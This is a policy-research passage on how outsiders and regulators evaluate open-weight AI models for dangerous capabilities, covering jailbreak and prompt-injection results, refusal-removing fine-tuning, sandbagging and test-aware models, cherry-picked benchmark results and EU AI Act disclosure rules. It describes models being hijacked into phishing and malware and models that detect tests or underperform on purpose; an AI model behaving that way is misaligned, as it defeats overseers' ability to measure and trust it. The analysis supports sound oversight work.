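In September 2025 CAISI published a larger study of the open-weight models R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with the closed GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 and with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on. In a simulated office, hijacked models sent phishing emails and ran malware.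 TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran copies of the weights on its own machines.

CAISI's evaluation wasn't politically neutral. The White House's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the US commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, while Ying and colleagues classed violations of "core socialist values" as unsafe. Each team's idea of safety partly reflects its own government's concerns. But researchers in both countries found that jailbreaks easily defeated DeepSeek's safeguards, a shared finding that bias towards one government would not explain.

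### V4-Pro in 2026

The safeguards appear to have improved little in the next generation. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI on requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack that needed little skill defeated its safeguards almost every time and left it with nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One of these attacks was already public for DeepSeek's previous model and needed no changes.

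V4-Pro's perfect record on direct requests is hard to reconcile with other results. Mistral found that it refused 51% of malicious cyber requests, and the Future of Life Institute's index gives it the worst possible score for refusing hazardous virology questions. The testers may have used different settings, but the wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. A harmful request is easier to recognise when it mentions an attack than when it looks like ordinary laboratory work, as a technical question about a virus does.

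CAISI saw a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop working attacks on known software flaws. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, including DeepSeek V4, but much more often than the American ones. A panel can learn very little from a single refusal rate unless it also knows what the testers asked.

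The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead measured V4-Pro's ability on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. On the short tasks, with five attempts at each, V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. One of the longer tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4-Pro did worse on it than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months before V4-Pro that had not been among the best hacking models of its time.

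These results are more useful for judging risk than another refusal rate. One full run of the network attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5. The low cost is worrying because an attacker with a modest budget could afford many more attempts. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there would not carry over directly to a well-protected company.

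### Tests that cover the other companies

Outsiders have tested DeepSeek's models much more than those of the other three companies. The widest comparison is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025). Of its 18 models, 13 came from the four companies, all open-weight: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral.

The laboratory rated the models as green, yellow or red in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risk, manipulation and self-replication. Green means that routine deployment is acceptable, yellow means that stronger safeguards and controlled deployment are needed, and red means that development or deployment should stop. No model was red in any area, and all were green for hacking. Most were yellow for manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were also yellow for biological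 and chemical risk, and said that a firmer answer would need more detailed work on how attackers might use them.

That was moderately reassuring in July 2025, but less so given which models were tested. The newest Meta model in the study was Llama 3.3, although Llama 4 had been available for three months. The only Mistral model had 24 billion parameters, and Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 flagship was missing. A panel could not safely apply the ratings to these companies' strongest open models of the time.

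The next version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added Alibaba's flagship and dropped the other three companies' models. Its list of 13 tested models includes the open-weight Qwen3-235B and the closed Qwen3-Max, but not Llama, DeepSeek or Mistral, which the introduction still mentions. Liu, Yu and colleagues made the hacking tests harder and found that models could solve easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that required long planning. The update does not include new biology tests.

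Neither Shanghai study nor any of the tests described above covers Meta's Muse Spark Open, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max or Mistral's Large 4, the newest large open-weight models from those companies. Testing of DeepSeek's recent models is also incomplete. In early December 2026, V4 Pro was still the latest DeepSeek model among the CAISI evaluations listed on the news page of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, although DeepSeek had updated the model in August. Open weights allow outsiders to test a model, but nobody is required to, and testers choose models that interest them or their governments.

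### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI has published the kind of study that these outside tests mostly lack. Before it released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe three steps:

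1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. Its general ability did not suffer.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions. These included laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted mistakes for it to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges, with a browser and a command line.

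In biology, retraining made a large difference. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

In hacking, by contrast, the extra training made little difference, because the original model had never refused the tests and so the researchers had no hidden ability to unlock. None of the models, including the closed o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints.

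Wallace and colleagues then asked whether the release would add to what attackers could already get. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. On four tests from SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible, and OpenAI took this into account when deciding to publish the weights.

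OpenAI's researchers did not retrain DeepSeek's R1-0528 or Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 Thinking, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. This was a cautious choice for deciding whether to release gpt-oss, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But a panel interested in the DeepSeek and Alibaba models can treat the figures only as a lower bound on those models' worst-case capabilities.

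Comparing each model with its rivals also has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Several releases could each add a small risk and together reach a dangerous level, so developers also need to consider absolute risk. DeepSeek's relative risk tiers have the same weakness.

Outside reviewers improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine, including better training data for the protocol test. But METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. METR also asked what result would have counted as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not tell METR what they were.

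Even with that omission, the study shows that a developer can publish worst-case results without publishing instructions. Wallace and colleagues described the training in general terms and kept the retrained weights private. Meta's current framework calls for similar testing before the company releases a frontier model's weights, so Meta has a public example to follow.

### Most results come after the release

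CAISI published its V4 Pro results a week after DeepSeek released the weights, and FAR.AI followed ten days later. Both evaluations were fast, but they came too late to affect the release. UK AISI describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as "persistent and irreversible".

Late results can still help security teams prepare for attackers who will use the model. Developers can also use them to fix the next version, but FAR.AI's experience with the recycled attack suggests that they don't always do so.

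When a developer launches a hosted model before releasing its weights, outsiders can start testing before the release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed it in the institutes' earlier tests.

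Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall estimate of its model's hacking ability rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said in August it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Mistral's October preview of Large 4 created a similar waiting period for the weights.

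Outsiders who test a model before its release usually have only black-box access. To retrain it, they would need the developer to share the weights in confidence.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Cisco spent less than $50 testing R1. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, a team skilled in machine learning and the ability to collect specialist data. The researchers also used OpenAI's own training software, which outsiders do not have.

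Even the government institutes have stopped well short of the testing that released weights allow in their published work. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro that had been trained to stop refusing requests, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities, so it thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official interface, not the weights.

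Teaching a model dangerous skills is harder than removing its refusals, because someone has to assemble suitable training material and check whether the model's answers would work. A panel could pay for serious retraining of a few important models, and once the weights were public it would not need the developers' permission.

### Biology is harder to check than hacking

Outsiders can often score a hacking test automatically by checking whether the model broke into the practice system. In biology, an expert usually has to judge whether an answer is correct, and testing it in a laboratory could be dangerous or illegal. Even harmless questions can take a lot of work. For OpenAI's new troubleshooting test, specialists wrote out procedures from their own laboratories that could not be found online, the researchers kept 52 of them, and 12 people with doctorates answered questions about them to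 set a human baseline.

CAISI keeps its sensitive biology questions private. It scores whether a model answers them and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that gives long, wrong answers could therefore look more dangerous than one that gives short, correct ones. UK AISI's comparison covers only hacking, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from it.

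Other researchers can repeat many of the hacking tests but far fewer of the hazardous biology tests, even though they have the same model. A panel that wants to know whether V4-Pro could help an amateur grow a pathogen will find that most of the public evidence measures whether the model refuses such requests.

### Models that behave differently under test

A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab tests models for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation to hide an ability. In 2025 it placed most models in the green zone for deception and scheming, the category that includes sandbagging, but several reasoning models in the yellow zone.

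Open weights give testers some help with models that recognise when they are being tested. Testers can rerun a fixed copy of the model on many disguised versions of a test, look in its internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, or retrain it on the task to see whether its score jumps. Meta's Muse Spark often recognised tests, but its weights are closed, so only Meta can run these checks on it freely. None of these methods guarantees that a model has shown everything it can do.

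### Hosted services and unreleased models

Many people use open-weight models through a company's website or app, where extra filters such as DeepSeek's risk controls may apply. CAISI, which downloaded V4 Pro and ran it without such filters, warns that tests of DeepSeek's own service could give different results, especially on safeguards. FAR.AI tested that service and got around its protections almost every time, so whatever filters DeepSeek was using did little in that test.

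Testing a downloaded model also reveals little about closed models from the same developer. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Max belong to the same series, but outsiders can retrain only the first. Meta ranks its closed Muse Wonder above Muse Spark Open, so even a thorough test of the open model would not show what the stronger one can do. If a developer has a more capable model that it has not announced, outsiders can't test it and may not know it exists.

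## What can a reader infer from a favourable report, or from silence?

People who test a model's weights learn what the model does, but they have to infer what its developer already knew from what the developer published, which is often little. The Future of Life Institute, for example, found no published biological tests for the DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba models it graded. Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers since the 1980s. In their models, silence counts heavily against a seller that everyone knows has evidence, but much less against one that may never have looked for any.

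### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, because buyers can easily count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because one with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

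Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again and so has the most to gain from misleading people. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) similarly shows that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Economists call the process unravelling. Smith explains it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 want to reveal their grades too. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from disclosure.

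If AI developers were in this position, nearly all of them would publish their test results. Most of them don't, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

### When the firm may not have run the tests

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not help competitors. In his model, as Smith presents it, investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information, and a manager without any cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, and investors cannot distinguish them from managers with no news.

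In a simple version for AI, the risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so a reader with no other evidence would estimate 0.5. There is a probability q that the firm has run tests, which reveal the exact risk. The firm wants the reader's estimate to be as low as possible. It can withhold a result but cannot lie about it.

The firm will publish any result below some threshold t and hide any result above it. A silent firm is therefore in one of two situations:

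- It ran no tests. This has probability 1 − q, and the average risk is 1/2.
- It ran the tests and hid the result. This has probability q(1 − t), and the average risk is (1 + t)/2, halfway between t and 1.

The reader's estimate after silence is the average of the two risks, weighted by their probabilities:

[(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)] = (1 − qt²) ÷ 2(1 − qt)

A firm whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent. If silence gave a higher estimate than t, firms with slightly worse results would publish too, and if it gave a lower one, firms with slightly better results would hide them. So t must equal the reader's estimate after silence:

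t = (1 − qt²) ÷ 2(1 − qt)

Multiplying out gives qt² − 2t + 1 = 0. This equation has two solutions, but one is above 1 whenever q is below 1, and risk cannot exceed 1. The other is:

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) ÷ q

| Chance that the firm ran tests (q) | Threshold, and reader's estimate after silence (t) | Average risk among firms hiding results | Share of silent firms that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
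| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 90% |

As q approaches 1, so does t, and firms publish everything, as in Grossman's example.

With 1,000 firms and q = 0.5, 500 firms run the tests, of which 293 publish their results and 207 hide them. The reader sees 707 silent firms and gives each an estimate of 0.59. This is much too favourable to the firms hiding results, which average 0.79, and somewhat too harsh on those that never tested, which average 0.50.

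If a trusted body confirmed which firms had run the tests, without revealing any results, the reader could assign 0.50 to the untested firms and 0.79 to the 207 firms known to be withholding results. Firms with results between 0.59 and 0.79 would now look better if they published. After they did, the remaining firms would average 0.90, and the unravelling would continue. A list of test names and dates could therefore lead firms to publish results they would otherwise withhold, and it would contain nothing useful to an attacker. Even this confirmation is missing for DeepSeek's reported internal evaluation of frontier risks.

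However, confirming which firms tested removes one incentive to test. When readers can't tell who tested, a firm that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one. With q = 0.5, readers' estimate averages 0.41 for a firm that tests and 0.59 for one that doesn't. Once readers know who tested, both averages are 0.50, so testing no longer improves a firm's image. A firm may still test to make its model safer, but a panel or regulator that asked for lists of tests would be wise to ask for a minimum set of tests as well.

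### When publishing is costly

Firms may also stay silent because publishing is expensive or helps competitors. Smith's lecture covers a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, in which everyone knows the firm has the information, but disclosing it has a fixed cost.

In the AI example, let q be 1 and suppose publishing is as bad for the firm as an increase of c in the reader's estimate of its risk. A firm at the threshold t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when t + c equals (1 + t)/2, the average risk of the silent firms, so t = 1 − 2c. If c is 0.1, firms publish results below 0.8, and the reader estimates the risk of silent firms at 0.9. If c is 0.5 or more, no firm publishes.

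In this model, silence is still a bad sign, but it no longer implies the worst possible result. Confirming that a firm ran the tests wouldn't make it publish the results, because readers already know it ran them. The remedy would be to reduce the drawbacks of publishing, for example by letting firms leave out dangerous details or share them with a recipient who must keep them private.

Smith notes that the model is often criticised because the cost of disclosure probably depends on what the firm has to disclose. This seems especially likely for dangerous-capability evaluations. A firm can safely publish an AI model's answers about pathogens if they contain nothing useful, but very informative answers could help an attacker. The most worrying results may therefore be the riskiest to publish in full. Publishing a summary score is much less risky, so concern about hazardous details doesn't explain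 why a developer would publish no score.

### Where the theory fits AI badly

Grossman limits his disclosure model to facts that outsiders can easily check, such as the number of oranges in a box or the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to verify. Meta's one-sentence conclusion that its open-weight model Llama 4 does not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks is more like the doctor's claim. A score on a public hacking test is easier to check, at least if outsiders can run the same model.

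Grossman argues that when buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Sellers of bad cars would lose money on such a warranty. A comparable warranty for an open-weight model would have to cover harm done by strangers, which might be enormous and hard to trace to the model. DeepSeek releases V4 under the MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties.

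The theory also depends on readers being sceptical of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more.

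AI customers get little feedback about severe risks, because catastrophes are rare and a customer may never learn which model an attacker used. Some may not even know that the risks exist. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist that is less likely to disclose a product's possible harms when more of its customers are unaware of them. An international scientific panel should be more sceptical than most customers, but it doesn't buy models, so a developer has less to lose from its suspicion.

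Developers may not always want to look safe. Mistral advertised Large 4's high hacking scores because security teams want a capable model. Smith also points out that real managers often disclose bad news, whereas basic models of disclosure assume that managers care only about the firm's short-term market value. Managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they stay quiet. AI developers sometimes disclose bad news too. Alibaba published poor safety results for its open-weight Qwen3-4B, and Meta reported a high biological rating for its closed Muse Spark.

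The worked example is therefore a poor way to estimate any real model's risk. It is more useful for showing why readers should treat a missing result differently when they know the test took place. They should also apply this reasoning to each kind of risk separately, because a developer may publish its hacking results and say nothing about biology.

### A flattering score for another model

A published result can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a well-documented example, although the result measured how much people liked the model's answers, not its safety.

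Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that anyone could download the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. It also advertised a score of 1417, which ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta attributed this score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, but the downloadable model was a different version.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also changed its policies and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd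 a week after the launch. The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models' scores often differed very little, so the fall in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions. Despite its title, the article notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained the models on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality users saw elsewhere to hosting services that were still setting up the models.

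Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was more direct in a later podcast interview, saying in the passage quoted by Willison that it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the leaderboard, and that the released model had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But LeCun may not have had first-hand knowledge. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

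Meta's label was accurate, but its launch post encouraged readers to credit the score to the model they could download. Readers could make the same mistake with a safety report if a developer tested a version with stronger refusals or extra filters and then released the weights without them. The mismatch could also be unintentional, since developers often keep training a model after the main tests. Mistral's Large 4, for example, changed during the three weeks before its weights came out.

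### Choosing the best result

Meta had also tested many versions on the leaderboard before the launch. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, let some companies test several models privately without publishing every score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled the leaderboard's comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private Meta models, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images.

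Publishing only the highest score gives a company an advantage because each score is partly luck. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that published only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models without improving its own. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

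Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private models, so they do not know how much Meta gained. Their simulations don't settle this either, because the paper puts the benefit at roughly 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the numbers behind the larger estimate have nothing to do with its leaderboard. Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

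LMArena's main defence was that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison objected that a company can still cherry-pick by using the private scores to decide which model to release. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 entry of a few weeks earlier.

A developer could select safety results in the same way. Suppose it measures a model's risk ten times, with each measurement equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and publishes only the lowest. The average is 0.5, but the published figure will typically be about 0.42. Readers can correct for this if they know there were ten measurements, but not from the published figure alone. Developers can also select whole tests, as DeepSeek may have done when it compared V4 Pro with American models. A useful safety report would therefore list every test and version tried.

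### Low scores from weak tests

Weak elicitation is harder to notice than concealment because nobody has to hide anything. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis first gave Llama 4 Scout, another open-weight model in the series, 36 points on its general index. The same model's score rose to 43 after Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A".

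A developer has good reason to find an error like this in a test of general ability, because a low score makes the developer look bad. It may be happy to accept the same error in a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, since a low score there makes the model look safer. Refusals can hide much more of a model's ability than such an error does, as OpenAI found when it retrained its open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

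A model that detects that it is being tested may produce a misleadingly good result. Meta's closed model Muse Spark often detected tests, but Meta decided that this was "not a blocking concern for release" (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

### Which of these faults do open weights expose?

Open weights help most when a developer has tested one version and released another. Outsiders can run the same test on the downloaded model and compare the scores, which took only a week in Meta's case. Developers could make the check easier by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file they tested, which anyone could compare with that of the released file. But a lower outside score does not prove that the versions differ, because a faulty set-up can make a good model perform badly. Al-Dahle's explanation about hosting services was therefore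 at least plausible. Outsiders also can't repeat the developer's test if it is private, as many biology tests are.

Access to a model's weights is less useful against selective reporting. Outsiders can run tests the developer left out and repeat published ones to see whether a score was lucky, but they cannot learn from the weights how many times the developer ran a test or what happened to unreleased versions. Singh and colleagues learned of Meta's 27 private models from traces on a public leaderboard, but a company that runs its safety tests internally leaves no such traces.

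If outside testers get a much better score than the developer did, they have shown that the developer underestimated the model. A similar score doesn't confirm the developer's result, because both teams may have done too little to elicit the model's capabilities. A developer's low biology score could therefore go unchallenged for a long time, even if it is too low.

Readers cannot tell from the weights whether a silent developer ever ran a test. This matters less when there are good outside results, because readers can rely on those instead of guessing what the silence means, but developers may respond by publishing less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can leave the reader worse off, because a firm has less reason to disclose if it expects other evidence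 to correct the reader's beliefs anyway. Readers would also have to wait, since most outside results on open-weight models come after the release.

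## What do these developers already tell governments in confidence?

A company that publishes nothing about a test may still have given the results to a regulator. Mistral, for example, had published no frontier safety framework by June 2026, but it has signed a European code under which developers send regulators unredacted evidence about their most powerful models. China and some American states also require confidential disclosure, though much less of it concerns weapons or cyberattacks.

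### Which open-weight models do the EU's rules cover?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these developers to test their models, including by deliberately attacking them, and to document the tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

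The exemption for open-source developers doesn't cover these duties. *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the licence must be free, without monetisation, so Alibaba's custom licence for the open-weight Qwen3.8-Max might not qualify anyway.

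The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

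This threshold may catch fewer open-weight models than their size suggests. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's published figures for its open-weight V3 give:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold, even though V3 is very large. V3 also came out before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to meet whatever duties apply to it. The European Commission says the threshold is under review. For now, a developer can know its model is below the threshold, but outsiders have to guess unless the developer publishes enough for them to repeat this calculation.

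EU rules can cover companies based outside Europe, including a Chinese developer that posts weights online, because the Commission counts a download as one way of placing a model on the EU market. But a law column on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The column argues that a dangerous unreleased model could therefore escape the duties.

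### Who has signed the Code of Practice?

Developers have some choice in how they show that they comply with the Act. The standard way is through a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Meta publicly refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025).

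Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself, through an API or with the source code. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

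The practical difference is mostly who has to act first. For a model with systemic risk, Mistral must send its evidence without being asked, in the format the Code prescribes. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba can choose and defend their own format, but the AI Office may have to ask them for details, and it can only ask the right questions if it has some idea of what evidence exists.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and notes that the Commission has not published the full list. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the four companies received one.

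### What goes into a Model Report?

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards from the summary.

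For the invented model from the start of this report, the two documents would differ as follows:

| Evidence | Model Report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| The score of 150 after a month of elicitation | Required, with an account of the method | High-level description of the results |
| The 200 questions and the model's answers | At least five random samples from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks | Not required |
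| The design of the trial with novices | Required | Not required |
| Management's reasons for accepting the risk | Detailed justification, including the margin of safety | Not specifically required |
| The two biologists' objection | Not specifically required, but the AI Office can ask about key decisions | Not required |

A Model Report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and describe how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. When testing the model, developers must match the elicitation that a realistic attacker could manage, and their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. For open weights, this comes close to the retraining that Meta's own framework calls for. The Code also requires independent outside testing unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the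 developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

So the AI Office should get most of what readers of public safety reports lack. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the AI Act fails to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Publication can expose a company to copying and reverse engineering, while regulators have strict duties to protect what they receive. The criticism seems too harsh for models with systemic risk, since the Code treats the two audiences very differently. But the Code leaves companies a lot of room to decide that the public needs no summary.

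The report's timing is a bigger weakness for open-weight models. The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market, and the AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the developer sends its main justification immediately. That may be acceptable for a closed model, which the developer can restrict later, but it is too late to stop an open-weight release.

### What might Mistral have sent?

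The list of signatories doesn't show which of their models count as posing systemic risk. If Mistral's open-weight Large 4 is one of them, the Code's deadlines suggest the AI Office knows much more about it than the public does.

Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Access through an API counts as placing a model on the market, so the Model Report would have been due that day, or by 27 October with the maximum extension. Signatories must also update the report before releasing a deliberate change that seriously undermines their case for the model's safety. One of the Code's examples is a material rise in the model's capabilities, so the extra training Mistral did before releasing the weights might well qualify.

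The Code also requires a safety framework with measurable risk tiers. A signatory must finalise it at least two weeks before the model reaches the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. For Large 4, that would mean a finished framework by about 22 September. Mistral's critics may be right that it hasn't published thresholds, but it may still have them. There may also be unpublished results from the less restricted version that state authorities and security companies tested.

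All this depends on whether Large 4 meets the legal definition, which the AI Office knows, and whether Mistral met its obligations, which the office can check.

### How the EU's own scientific panel gets access

The EU has a panel of outside scientists who can see confidential evidence under certain conditions. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of its 60 members on 1 June. They serve two-year terms and advise on topics including systemic risks and methods for evaluating models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

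Members can't simply ask to look through the AI Office's files. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The panel has a specific task, with one member as rapporteur and usually two others as contributors.
2. At least a third of the members, so 20 of the current 60, authorise the rapporteur to request information.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary.
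4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it needs more details from the rapporteur, the two weeks start only once it has them.
5. If it agrees, the Commission can send a formal request to the developer.
6. The rapporteur declares that the information will be used only for the stated purpose and describes how the group will protect it.
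7. The AI Office gives access through a secure system for a limited time, which it can extend.

The AI Office can still refuse at the last stage if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. Only the rapporteur and contributors, normally at most three people, see the documents. The panel must publish its opinions, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

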